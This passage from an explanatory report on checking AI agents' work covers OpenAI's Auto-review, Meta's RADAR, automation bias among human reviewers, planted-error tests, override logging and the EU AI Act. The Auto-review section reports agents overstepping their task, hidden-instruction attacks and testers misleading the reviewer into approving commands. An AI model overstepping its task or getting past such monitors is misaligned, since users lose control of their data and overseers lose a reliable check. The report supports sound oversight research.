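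The verifier also needs its own evidence. With the milder flaw, checking everything raised the final error from 11.57% to 11.80% when the verifier was always wrong in the flawed cases.

All of these votes are synthetic, so a team has to label some of its own cases at each vote split to find out which situation it is in. Kohli's panel of nine real models resembles the milder situation. Its unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, and Kohli's totals imply that the rest were wrong about 37% of the time. For a panel like that, the split votes are probably still the better place to start.

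### Auto-review, which decides at once

OpenAI's Codex normally works in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can reach. Until recently, it had to ask the user before acting outside the sandbox, unless the user had given it full access. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that decides in the user's place whether to allow such actions, considering the user's intent, the security policy and the action's likely effect.

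In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions within OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review examined the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. With manual approval, the user would have had to review all 720 requests.

The reviewer's denial binds Codex but is provisional, because it comes with a reason and the user can overrule it. Repeated denials end the run, so Codex cannot keep retrying until the reviewer approves. An approval takes effect immediately, so approving an irreversible action is final in practice, even though a wrong approval is more dangerous than a wrong denial.

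In a separate measurement, Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests, but this rate does not show how many of the approvals were right. OpenAI used synthetic cases to estimate how often Auto-review catches dangerous actions. It denied 90.3% of the actions in which an agent overstepped its task, for example by transferring data that the user had not meant to share. It denied 99.3% of the actions in three categories of attack by hidden instructions and 90.2% across all the attack categories, although Trębacz and colleagues considered most of the additional misses not serious enough to block. They also report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee.

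### RADAR, which leaves time for objections

At Meta, some acceptances remain provisional for a while. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, which approves and merges code changes without human review if they pass a series of checks. Fixed rules first exclude sensitive code. A statistical model then predicts how likely the change is to cause an incident, and a language model must find no sign of risk in it.

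RADAR merges an approved change from an AI agent after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. Engineers whose own changes pass the checks can merge them immediately and have a person review them afterwards, or skip the review if the changes meet stricter criteria. RADAR also uses past errors to decide what to accept. Meta's AI coding tool works from stored sets of instructions, and if changes made with one set have caused an incident in the past 60 days, RADAR stops automatically merging changes made with that set.

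RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Engineers reversed RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and production incidents occurred at one fiftieth the rate. These comparisons are weak evidence of how well RADAR checks changes, because it selects low-risk ones in the first place.

The risk model alone could produce a large difference. Adams and colleagues illustrate it with a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose 10,000 changes cause 100 incidents. The 1,000 flagged changes would cause 60 of them, a rate of 6%, and the other 9,000 would cause 40, a rate of 0.44%. Even if nobody reviewed anything, the flagged changes would cause incidents at more than 13 times the rate of the others. RADAR's selection is often stricter. For most AI-written changes, only the safest half or fifth can qualify.

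Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is not a causal estimate. A fairer comparison would take only changes that qualify for RADAR and randomly send some of them to human reviewers.

### Four states for a verdict

A system that keeps verdicts open needs to record where each one stands. Four states are enough for most purposes.

| State | Meaning | What puts an item in this state |
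|---|---|---|
| Provisional | The verdict is in force but nobody has settled the matter | The verifier judges a new or revised item |
| Confirmed | Further evidence supports the verdict | A decisive test or an independent review agrees with it |
| Contested | There is a specific reason to doubt the verdict | Someone submits new evidence, or a reviewer overturns the acceptance of something the item relies on |
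| Overturned | Another decision has replaced the verdict | A reviewer overrides it, or a decisive test contradicts it |

In the earlier example, a verifier accepted a revenue table with one wrong figure, and another agent calculated growth rates from it. The table and the growth rates are both accepted provisionally at first. When a reader notices that the figure differs from the published accounts, the table becomes contested. A reviewer checks the accounts, confirms the error and overturns the table's acceptance. The growth rates then automatically become contested. Something similar happened with OpenAI's three withdrawn manuscripts, where an error in one undermined the two that relied on it.

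A verdict's state does not determine what people may do with the item before the verdict is final, so the system needs a separate rule for that. For example, the rule might let users keep reading a contested report but not pay a contested invoice.

A provisional verdict should not become confirmed just because time has passed. When RADAR's delay ends without an objection, the change goes in, even though nobody may have looked at it. A confirmed verdict can become contested again if new evidence appears, but the people who can reopen it may want to require stronger evidence than they would for a provisional one.

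An override takes effect immediately, but the reviewer's decision is a new verdict that can also be wrong. That verdict should start as provisional unless it rests on a decisive test or on the requester's own statement of what she wanted.

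## Setting up human review so that an override carries information

A reviewer who approves everything adds no information to the verifier's verdicts, however skilled she is. A reviewer's approval or objection is informative only if she would object to faulty items and approve good ones.

In the running example, the verifier accepts 780 items, of which 60 are wrong, so the odds that an accepted item is right are 12 to 1. Suppose a reviewer objects to a share *d* of the wrong items and a share *f* of the right ones. When she agrees with an acceptance, the odds become

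odds after agreement = 12 × (1 − *f*) / (1 − *d*)

The reviewer in the earlier cost calculation caught 80% of wrong items and flagged 10% of right ones. Her agreement raises the odds that an item is right from 12 to 1 to 54 to 1, so 1.8% of the items she agrees with are wrong. A reviewer who never objects leaves the odds at 12 to 1. So does one who objects to a tenth of all items at random, whether he approves an item or overrides it.

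### Why reviewers agree too easily

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Psychologists studied it in aviation, medicine and the military long before language models existed. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which attributed the bias to how people divide their attention. The 2026 paper adds that language models give fluent explanations with their answers, which makes them more credible.

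Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, observed the problem in 36 people who worked on Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent delivered correct code, code with a defect that the automated checks missed, or code that visibly failed the checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures, but they often missed the silent defects and still felt confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to how well she has checked.

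Volume makes this worse. In the developer survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 140 of 202 respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents generate, and about half had difficulty spotting problems in code that looked plausible. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that reviewers tire with every request, so a system that escalates more can end up less safe. Suppose 60 of the 780 accepted items are wrong, and a reviewer reads half of the items, including 30 of the wrong ones. If she catches 80% of those 30, she finds 24 errors. If reading all 780 tired her so much that she caught only 40% of the 60, she would still find 24.

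Sometimes the reviewer lacks the information to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that work on users' files and found that user review had contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 cases, users had switched on automatic approval because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For instance, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

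A reviewer may also see a fault and approve the item anyway. Dan Leiva, who runs an AI advisory firm, says in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* that nobody will stop a process if they are penalized for it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points to a related conflict: the person overseeing an agent is often the one who needs its work finished. If she approves a faulty item to meet a deadline, her approval looks the same in the records as one from a reviewer who found nothing.

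Human review adds something that automated review does not. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that software projects adopted only 16.6% of AI agents' code review suggestions, a significantly lower share than for human suggestions. The adopted AI suggestions also increased the code's length and complexity more than the adopted human ones did. Adoption does not prove that a suggestion was correct, but people also exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code, which suggests that they were not simply approving it without scrutiny. It remains unclear how much automation bias and fatigue affect such reviewers, and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled and field studies of the question.

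### Judging before seeing the verdict

A reviewer who has already seen the verdict cannot show what she would have decided without it. The remedy is to record two decisions.

1. The reviewer examines the item, together with the user's request and the criteria, and records a judgement before seeing the verdict.
2. The system shows her the verdict and the evidence behind it.
3. She records a final decision, which may differ from her first judgement.

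The order matters because a verdict influences where reviewers look. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of code with planted faults. Some started from a review written by ChatGPT. They kept 89% of the issues it raised and looked mostly at the places it pointed to, but they did not find more of the serious faults than developers who worked without it. The model is now old, but a better one might not remove the effect, since another group given a review that correctly listed every planted fault also looked mainly where it pointed. A reviewer who searches only where the verifier has searched is unlikely to find what the verifier missed.

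The two decisions together are more informative than the final one alone.

| First judgement | Final decision | What the pair suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the verdict | Verdict stands | The reviewer reached the same conclusion without seeing the verdict |
| Different from the verdict | Verdict stands | The verifier's evidence persuaded the reviewer, or she gave in |
| Different from the verdict | Override | The reviewer considered the evidence and still disagreed |
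| Same as the verdict | Override | The evidence exposed a problem that the reviewer had missed at first |

If a team stores only the final decision, it cannot tell whether the reviewer agreed independently or gave in. A short note on what changed the reviewer's mind helps distinguish giving in from being persuaded.

The first step costs the most, because the reviewer has to read the whole item without help from the verifier. At the earlier figure of 5 per review, reading a random tenth of the 780 accepted items would cost 390 and would show how often reviewers agree with verdicts they have not seen. The second step requires the reviewer to look at each item again and the verifier to produce evidence that a person can inspect. Presenting that evidence more clearly may save time without improving the decision. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, participants using an interface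 that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions found errors faster and felt more confident but were no more accurate. The third step adds only a few seconds.

### EduPanel's planted errors

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) followed this order to test an AI system that grades teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience watched 12 videos and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the system's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each score, and could revise their own. The researchers had replaced some of the system's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away from the original. They warned the experts that the system could be wrong but did not mention the planted errors. They later discarded 8 of the 34 altered scores, for reasons such as the experts not clearly agreeing on the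 right score, leaving 26.

The experts disagreed with the planted errors in 44% of cases and with the system's correct scores in 10%. They caught overly generous scores 51% of the time and overly harsh ones 40% of the time, but these figures rest on only 9 and 17 planted errors, respectively. They caught errors of two points 29% of the time and errors of four points 55% of the time, so any such result depends on how subtle the planted errors are.

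Grading videos differs from checking code or records, but the rates give a sense of scale. If a reviewer in the running example did equally well, her agreement would raise the odds that an accepted item is right from 12:1 to about 19:1. The share of wrong items would fall from 7.7% of all accepted items to 4.9% of those she agreed with.

Experts often recognised a bad score without changing their own rating. They revised their ratings in 21% of the cases where they had seen a planted error, hardly more than the 17% for correct scores. An expert who had already given a sensible score had no reason to change it when the system offered a bad one. A log of revised ratings would therefore have missed many of the objections, so reviewers should say whether the verdict is wrong as well as giving their own answer.

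Seeing the system's scores also seemed to help. On the scores that the researchers had not altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. The gain was smaller, 0.05 to 0.10 points, when Dong and colleagues compared the ratings with reference scores made without the AI, and some of it may have come from practice. The benefit is clear in one case, a video on cell division that placed DNA replication in the wrong phase. All 12 experts had first accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but the system detected the error. A reviewer's first judgement also needs checking, and the second step allows for that.

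The study had no group that saw the system's scores before judging, so it cannot show how much judging first helped the experts detect errors.

### A trace audit with the labels in view

*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) raises a concern about the effect of visible labels. Agents solved arithmetic problems with a calculator that sometimes returned a wrong result. Programs then labelled each *trace*, the record of an agent's steps, to show such things as whether the final answer was correct and whether the agent had rechecked a result. One of the researchers reviewed 90 traces with these labels visible and, for 67 of them, confirmed all the labels in one step.

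The reviewer agreed with the program every time about whether the answer was correct, but all of that agreement came from the 67 traces confirmed in one step. Adeniji and colleagues acknowledge that this way of reviewing favours agreement. They also had two annotators label 40 randomly chosen traces without seeing any labels, and these annotators agreed with the program about correctness on every trace. Without this blind check, we could not tell that the first reviewer's agreement was probably justified.

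It was much harder to settle whether an agent had rechecked a result. The first reviewer agreed with the program on 83% of the traces compared, but agents rarely rechecked anything, so much of that agreement could have arisen by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of labels agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they match completely, was only 0.29. The program had counted any repeated calculation as a check, even when the agent was stuck in a loop. The blind annotators agreed with the program no better (kappas of 0.28 and −0.18), and their kappa with each other was also 0.29. When people disagree this much about what a label means, an override may reflect only how the reviewer read the question, and a clearer definition would help more than another reviewer.

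### Keeping disagreement possible

Judging the work before seeing the verifier's verdict protects a reviewer from its influence, but she also needs a manageable queue and a real choice. Teams can limit her load by escalating only items whose expected damage justifies a review, though some items will then go out without a review or have to wait for one. Fewer requests don't necessarily mean less oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more of an agent's actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often.

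If reviewers see only rejected items, they know the verifier's verdict before they start reading. In the running example, a team could mix the 220 rejected items with 220 accepted ones chosen at random. The extra reviews would cost 1,100, and needless repairs to good items that reviewers flag would add about 400. About 17 of the added items would be wrong.

Random items contain too few errors to show how well a reviewer detects them, since a sample of 78 accepted items includes only about six wrong ones. Testers can therefore plant errors, by attaching an acceptance to an item with a known fault or a rejection to a good item, and see what the reviewer does. They also need to include ordinary correct verdicts, because a reviewer who objected to everything would catch every planted error. Someone has to write the errors, check that a reviewer could detect them from the material provided, and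 remove them before release. A precise estimate of a reviewer's detection rate requires many planted errors. If she catches 16 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from 58% to 92%.

Planted errors, combined with the two recorded decisions, also help to show why review fails. A reviewer who misses a fault in her first judgement may need more time, context or skill. If she notes the fault at first but approves the item after seeing the verifier's acceptance, she may be deferring to the verifier or afraid to hold up the work.

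Rejecting an item should also take no more work than accepting it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some participants had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong, and this made them more likely to accept incorrect figures. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. A team can avoid this problem by letting reviewers send an item back to the producer without correcting it, though the item then needs another attempt and another check. It can also ask reviewers for a brief reason whether they accept or reject the item, as *Think Before You Accept* (2026) did in an experiment with students who were choosing among AI writing suggestions.

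Beck and colleagues found that attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic factors did, and that sceptics caught errors more reliably. The researchers measured these attitudes and did not assign them at random, so the result doesn't show that a team could improve its reviews by making its staff more sceptical. Another limitation is that the participants were online workers with no stake in the reports.

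Authority is the hardest condition to supply, because a manager who lets reviewers stop a release has to accept delays, some of which turn out to be unnecessary. In the running example, a careful reviewer of all 780 accepted items would hold back 72 good ones along with 48 bad ones. If her manager punished each of the 72 as a mistake, she would soon have a reason to approve everything.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

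The EU AI Act makes part of this a legal duty for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply these systems in a form that lets overseers remain aware of automation bias, decide not to use the system, "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and stop it. These duties are to be proportionate to the circumstances. According to the Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

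The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet, because a July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products, such as machinery or medical devices, that fall under the product-safety laws in Annex I. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, describes the Annex III systems as stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. A verifier that checks ordinary code changes or research reports would normally fall outside both groups, but one that checks an agent's ranking of job applicants might not.

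Article 14 guarantees the power to override but sets no standard for using it well. It does not require reviewers to judge an item before seeing the system's output or to give reasons for a decision, and it sets no maximum workload or minimum error-detection rate. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* objects that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address how design and context cause automation bias. It also argues that the duty to enable awareness is difficult to enforce. Awareness may not help much, since the EduPanel experts were warned directly that the system could be wrong and still missed more than half of the planted errors.

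The article comes closest to requiring independent judgement in its rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. But the rule lets both people see the system's match before forming a view.

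## Recording overrides and weighing them as evidence

An override changes what happens to an item, but the log should keep the verifier's original verdict and record the override beside it. If the software instead changes "rejected" to "accepted" in the database, the verdict is lost, and nobody can later work out whether the verifier or the reviewer was right.

### What the record contains

Here is an invented record for the revenue table from earlier sections. The user wanted five years of revenue in euros, excluding a subsidiary the company had since sold.

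| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Revenue table, version 2 |
| Specification | Version 3, which excludes the sold subsidiary |
| Verifier | Accounts checker, version 7 |
| Verdict | Rejected |
| Verifier's evidence | The table gives €41.2 million for 2023, and the published accounts give €44.6 million |
| Reviewer's first judgement | Right |
| What the reviewer saw | First the table, the request and a breakdown of the 2023 accounts by subsidiary, then the verdict and its evidence |
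| Reviewer's final judgement | Override, release the table |
| Reason | The published total includes the sold subsidiary, which earned €3.4 million |
| Time spent | 6 minutes before seeing the verdict, 2 minutes after |
| Later outcome | Five weeks later, a reader found that the amount for 2021 still included the subsidiary |

The verifier rejected a table that was wrong, but for a bad reason. The reviewer recognized that the reason was bad and released the table with a different mistake still in it. A team would probably conclude that the verifier had been too strict if the log held only "rejected" and "overridden". The full record shows that the verifier needs the breakdown by subsidiary, and that the reviewer had it for only one of the five years.

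The version numbers matter because the request, the verifier and the item can all change. If the user had asked for the subsidiary's removal after the verifier ran, the verifier and the reviewer would have judged the item against different requests. Time spent is a weaker clue. Twenty seconds on a long report suggests that the reviewer didn't read it, but she could also spend an hour on it and read it badly.

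Singh and colleagues, who study doctors' responses to AI recommendations, propose a similar record that covers the patient's condition, the recommendation, the response, the action taken, the clinician, the organisation's payment arrangements and the later outcome. They warn that even ten seconds of form-filling per decision is too much for someone who handles dozens of recommendations an hour, so they want responses to take one or two clicks. In the revenue example, software could fill in most of the fields, leaving the reviewer to enter her two judgements and the reason.

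The log should also record when a reviewer confirms a rejection. Otherwise, a reviewer who examined 220 rejections and overrode 100 looks the same as one who examined 100 and overrode them all, even though the second reviewer's overrides are no evidence of which items are right.

Partial changes should be recorded too. A reviewer might correct one amount and release the rest of the table, or accept one of the verifier's objections and dismiss two others. Singh and colleagues consider a clinician's modification of a recommendation the most informative response, because it shows that the recommendation was nearly right and how to improve it. The system learns much less from a bare rejection, so they also want to record what the clinician did instead.

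*What Makes a Good AI Review?* (Jin, 2026) applies the same idea to AI reviews of research papers. For each concern that the official reviewers raised, the framework records how the area chair, who recommends acceptance or rejection, treated it after the discussion. The chair might have considered it a decisive obstacle, an acceptable limitation, resolved or dismissed. In a pilot with 48 papers, most of the AI systems marked between 25% and 55% of their concerns about accepted papers as decisive. The framework counts all of these as overstated because it assumes that an accepted paper has no decisive obstacles, but some of the concerns were still real weaknesses. A log containing only the overall verdict and its reversal would not show whether a verifier had invented problems or exaggerated real ones.

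### Five reasons for an override

Research on medical software has traditionally treated overrides as failures. A systematic review that Singh and colleagues cite found that clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. Researchers usually explained that the alerts were not specific enough, interrupted the work or came so often that people stopped reading them, and they usually aimed to reduce the number of overrides.

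Singh and colleagues argue that this wastes information. When a clinician considers a recommendation and chooses something else, she shows which action she prefers for that patient, and the patient's later health is some evidence of whether she chose well. But she may have overridden the recommendation for any of five reasons, and each calls for a different response. The last column of the table extends their scheme to verifiers.

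| Reason | Clinical example | What it should update | Equivalent in checking an agent's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private context | The patient admits to not taking a medicine, which the chart doesn't show | The information the system has about patients | The reviewer knows that the user has changed the request |
| Judgement | An experienced doctor rejects a drug because the patient's potassium is too high | The system's estimate of which action is best | The reviewer reads the same evidence and finds the verifier's criterion too strict |
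| Workflow | There is no time to counsel the patient at this visit | Nothing, and the case stays out of the training data | The reviewer releases a flawed report to meet a deadline |
| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The system's record of local rules | Company policy requires a lawyer to see the item first |
| Capability | A nurse practitioner has never started a patient on this drug | The estimate of the clinician's skill, and perhaps the support on offer | The reviewer can't follow a proof and holds it back to be safe |

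Only a clinician making a judgement override directly disputes the recommendation on the evidence the system had. Clinicians rarely label their reasons, so Singh and colleagues infer them from the alternative the clinician chose, her past overrides, what skilled peers do in similar cases, and any reason she gave. They suggest assigning a probability to each of the five reasons, since several may apply at once.

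An acceptance can be uninformative too. Singh and colleagues imagine three clinicians who receive the same recommendation to start a patient with heart failure on a drug that the guidelines favour. An experienced doctor checks the patient's test results and accepts. A nurse practitioner, two years out of training, agrees with the guidelines but doesn't trust himself to start the treatment, so he refers the patient to a cardiologist. A third clinician, who accepts 95% of recommendations, accepts this one without much thought. A simple count gives two votes for the drug and one against, but only the experienced doctor's response provides much evidence about whether the recommendation was good.

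### Weighting overrides by skill

To learn from such responses, Singh and colleagues use a *preference model*, which estimates the value of actions from the choices people make. Let *R*(*s*, *a*, *c*) be the value of action *a* for a patient in state *s* under payment arrangements *c*. If the system recommends *r* and the clinician considers an alternative *a*′, then

probability that she prefers *a*′ = σ(β(κ) × [*R*(*s*, *a*′, *c*) − *R*(*s*, *r*, *c*)])

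Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and 0 into 50%. The clinician's capability in this area of medicine, κ, lies between 0 and 1, and β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ. When β is larger, the choice depends more on the difference in value and less on chance, so a skilled clinician's choice is stronger evidence. The formula includes the payment arrangements because a clinic that earns money from each visit has a reason to prefer a referral whatever the patient needs.

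The system has to estimate both the values and the clinicians' capabilities, so it alternates between them. It first holds the values fixed and rates each clinician's capability by how well those values predict her choices. Then it holds the ratings fixed and re-estimates the values, giving more weight to clinicians with higher ratings, and repeats both steps.

The weighting is meant to prevent what Singh and colleagues call *suppression bias*, in which a system stops giving advice that is correct but difficult to follow. Suppose 50 clinicians receive the recommendation about the heart drug. The 35 who lack experience with the drug refer their patients, and the 15 with experience accept the recommendation. A system that counts all 50 responses equally learns that referral is better and stops recommending the drug, although the 35 needed help prescribing it.

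The weighting prevents this only if the experienced clinicians' rating, β, is more than about 1.5 times that of the others. In the proposed training method, β appears both inside the probability and as a weight on each case, so with only two options, each choice counts in proportion to β². If the experienced clinicians' β is twice that of the others, their choices outweigh the others' by 60 to 35. If it is only 1.4 times as large, their choices total about 29 against 35, and the advice still disappears.

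The method is also partly circular, because it rates clinicians by their agreement with values it learned from the same clinicians. If the highest-rated clinicians share a bad habit, the weighting reinforces it. A clinician who often acts on information the system lacks could also look unpredictable, and so unskilled, unless the system correctly identifies her reasons. Singh and colleagues acknowledge the circularity and propose to check the learned values against patients' outcomes. That check needs careful causal analysis, because the patients whom doctors refer may have been sicker to begin with.

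Singh and colleagues also describe a mistake that the system can't correct by itself. Once the system stops making a recommendation, nobody can accept or override that recommendation, so no new evidence appears that dropping it was wrong. A team that removes a check from its verifier after repeated overrides faces the same problem. Singh and colleagues recommend occasionally presenting the dropped advice in test cases.

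This framework comes from a company, Altitude, and grew out of a single healthcare deployment. Its numbers are illustrative, and Singh and colleagues say they will report its validation separately. The list of reasons is still useful without the learning method, though, and is partly compatible with the older view. If reviewers override nine out of ten verdicts, something has gone wrong, and the reasons help show whether the problem is the verifier, the reviewers or the time they have.

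### How much one override tells

Suppose a reviewer overrides a verdict because she believes it is wrong. In the running example, the verifier rejects 220 items, including 80 that are right. The reviewer from the earlier cost calculation catches 80% of wrong items and flags 10% of right ones, so she accepts 90% of right items and 20% of wrong ones.

| Stage | Right items | Wrong items | Chance that an item is right |
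|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier rejects the item | 80 | 140 | 36% |
| A reviewer overrides the rejection | 72 | 28 | 72% |
| A second reviewer independently agrees with her | 65 | 6 | 92% |

Each "right" from such a reviewer multiplies the odds that the item is right by 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5. The odds are 4 to 7 after the rejection, 18 to 7 after the override, and 81 to 7 after a second "right". She leaves 120 rejections in place, and only 8 of those items are right, so a confirmation lowers the chance that an item is right from 36% to 7%.

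If the team obeys all 100 overrides, it recovers 72 right items and releases 28 wrong ones. Including the items that the verifier accepted, the team then releases 880 items, of which 88 are wrong, and the error rate rises from 7.7% to 10%. Obeying every override is worthwhile only if releasing a wrong item does less than about 2.6 times as much harm as recovering a right one does good (72 / 28). Having a second person review the 100 overridden items would cost 500 at the earlier price of 5 per review. It would stop about 22 of the 28 wrong items and hold back about 7 of the 72 right ones.

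The second reviewer has to judge each item for herself. If she copies the first reviewer, she agrees with all 100 overrides, and the chance that an item is right stays at 72%. If she copies half the time and judges independently the rest of the time, she agrees with about 85 overrides, and those items have an 80% chance of being right. The record would show two approvals in every case, which is another reason to note what each reviewer saw.

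Overrides of acceptances are less reliable. If the same reviewer read all 780 accepted items, only 48 of her 120 objections (40%) would be correct, because 92% of the items are already right.

The producer's error rate also matters. If the producer erred on 5% of its items, an item whose rejection was overridden would have a 92% chance of being right. At an error rate of 40%, the chance would be 49%.

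These calculations assume that the reviewer makes mistakes as often on rejected items as on others. But an item that the verifier wrongly rejects may also look suspicious to a person, for instance because the code is correct but unusual. If she recognised only 60% of the wrongly rejected items as right, her overrides would be correct 63% of the time instead of 72%. The calculations also don't apply to overrides she made for other reasons, such as a deadline, because these may not be evidence that the item is right.

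### Estimating reviewers' error rates without an answer key

A team can measure a reviewer's error rates with planted errors or with items whose labels it trusts. When it has neither, it can estimate the rates from how often several reviewers agree, using a method that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. For each reviewer, let *u* be the share of right items that she calls right and *v* the share of wrong items that she calls right. Let *p* be the share of all items that are right.

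1. Make a first guess about each item, such as the majority's opinion.
2. Treat the guesses as an answer key, and calculate *p* and each reviewer's *u* and *v*.
3. Use these rates to work out a new chance that each item is right. Start with the odds *p* / (1 − *p*). Multiply them by *u* / *v* for every reviewer who called the item right, and by (1 − *u*) / (1 − *v*) for every reviewer who called it wrong.
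4. Repeat the second and third steps, counting each item as partly right and partly wrong according to its chance, until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose three reviewers, each as accurate as the reviewer in the example, independently judge the 220 rejected items. On average, all three call 59 items right, two call 33 right, one calls 56 right, and none calls the other 72 right. The majority would accept 92 items. If the majority's verdicts are treated as correct, the reviewers appear to call 88% of right items and 15% of wrong items right. With these average counts, further rounds of estimation bring those figures to the true 90% and 20%, and the estimated share of right items to 36%. Real counts vary by chance, so the estimates would only come close.

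The results also show that when two of the three reviewers call a rejected item right and one calls it wrong, the chance that it is right is only 59%.

The method needs at least three reviewers. Two reviewers' answers give only three independent proportions, but the model has five unknowns (*p*, two values of *u* and two of *v*). With three reviewers, there are seven independent proportions and seven unknowns.

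The method's main weakness is that it assumes reviewers make mistakes independently. Suppose one of three reviewers copies another, while the third works alone. Because the first two always agree, they appear to make no mistakes, and the method treats their shared answers as the truth. It then estimates that the third reviewer, who is just as good, marks only 70% of right items as right and marks 25% of wrong items as right. These estimates fit the data perfectly, so the team couldn't detect the error from the answers alone.

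Reviewers can also make the same mistakes without copying each other. They may all find the same items hard, misread the same line of the specification or follow a verdict they saw too early. In each case, the method can overestimate their accuracy because they agree. The data would also fit equally well if every label were reversed and most reviewers were usually wrong, so the team has to assume that most do better than chance. Adding some items with known answers helps with both problems.

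Singh and colleagues rate clinicians with a method related to this one. They also infer skill from how well clinicians fit a model built from the clinicians' own choices, so they need patients' outcomes as an outside check.

### Overrides in hiring, bail and forecasting

Several field studies have compared people's overrides with the advice they rejected. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examined 15 firms that used a test to help fill low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could override the rating. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while a higher-rated applicant from the same pool was not hired. According to the paper's 2017 revision, managers made on average 22% of the possible exceptions in their pools.

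The firms wanted people who would stay, since the median worker left after 99 days. Introducing the test lengthened employment by about a quarter. But among the 445 managers, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher made hires who stayed for 6% to 7% less time. Firms sometimes later hired applicants whom a manager had passed over, which allowed a more direct comparison. Greens and yellows passed over for a red applicant stayed 12% to 14% longer than the red one. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed only 4% longer, a difference that could be chance.

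The managers might have been choosing people who worked faster but left sooner. Hoffman and colleagues had output figures for about a quarter of the workers and found no sign of this. The researchers saw who was hired but not who received an offer, so a manager whose green applicants had all declined would seem to have made exceptions. The result held in pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this error is less likely. Still, the study compares managers who chose how many exceptions to make, so it isn't an experiment. The managers also rarely worked with the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

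Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges in a large American city and 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant before trial, based on the risk of a missed court date or another arrest. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release, 54% of those to detain, and 18% overall.

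A judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, even if she predicts it well. The researchers therefore compared each judge's results with what would have happened if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. Nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have come to court, so they also had to estimate the missing outcomes. Because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, they could estimate the misconduct rate for a whole risk group from the results of the judges who released nearly everyone in it.

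On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides no better than random choices. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, so a person and an algorithm together can outperform the algorithm alone.

The successful judges overrode about as often as the others, and for similar defendants. They seemed to differ in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less successful judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. A judge's override rate would therefore not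 have shown whether her overrides were good.

A team needs a lot of data to rank its reviewers by the quality of their overrides. The judges Angelova and colleagues studied heard about 610 cases each on average, and most estimates of individual judges' performance were still too imprecise to be reliable.

The direction of an override matters in forecasting too. For *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 demand forecasts from supply-chain companies, where planners adjust computer-generated figures. Upward adjustments were much less likely than downward ones to improve accuracy and more often went in the wrong direction, which the researchers attribute to optimism. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), an earlier report from the same project, concluded that the four companies it studied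 adjusted their forecasts too often. A team that found a similar pattern among its reviewers could ask for a second opinion only on overrides in the less reliable direction.

### When overrides catch real errors

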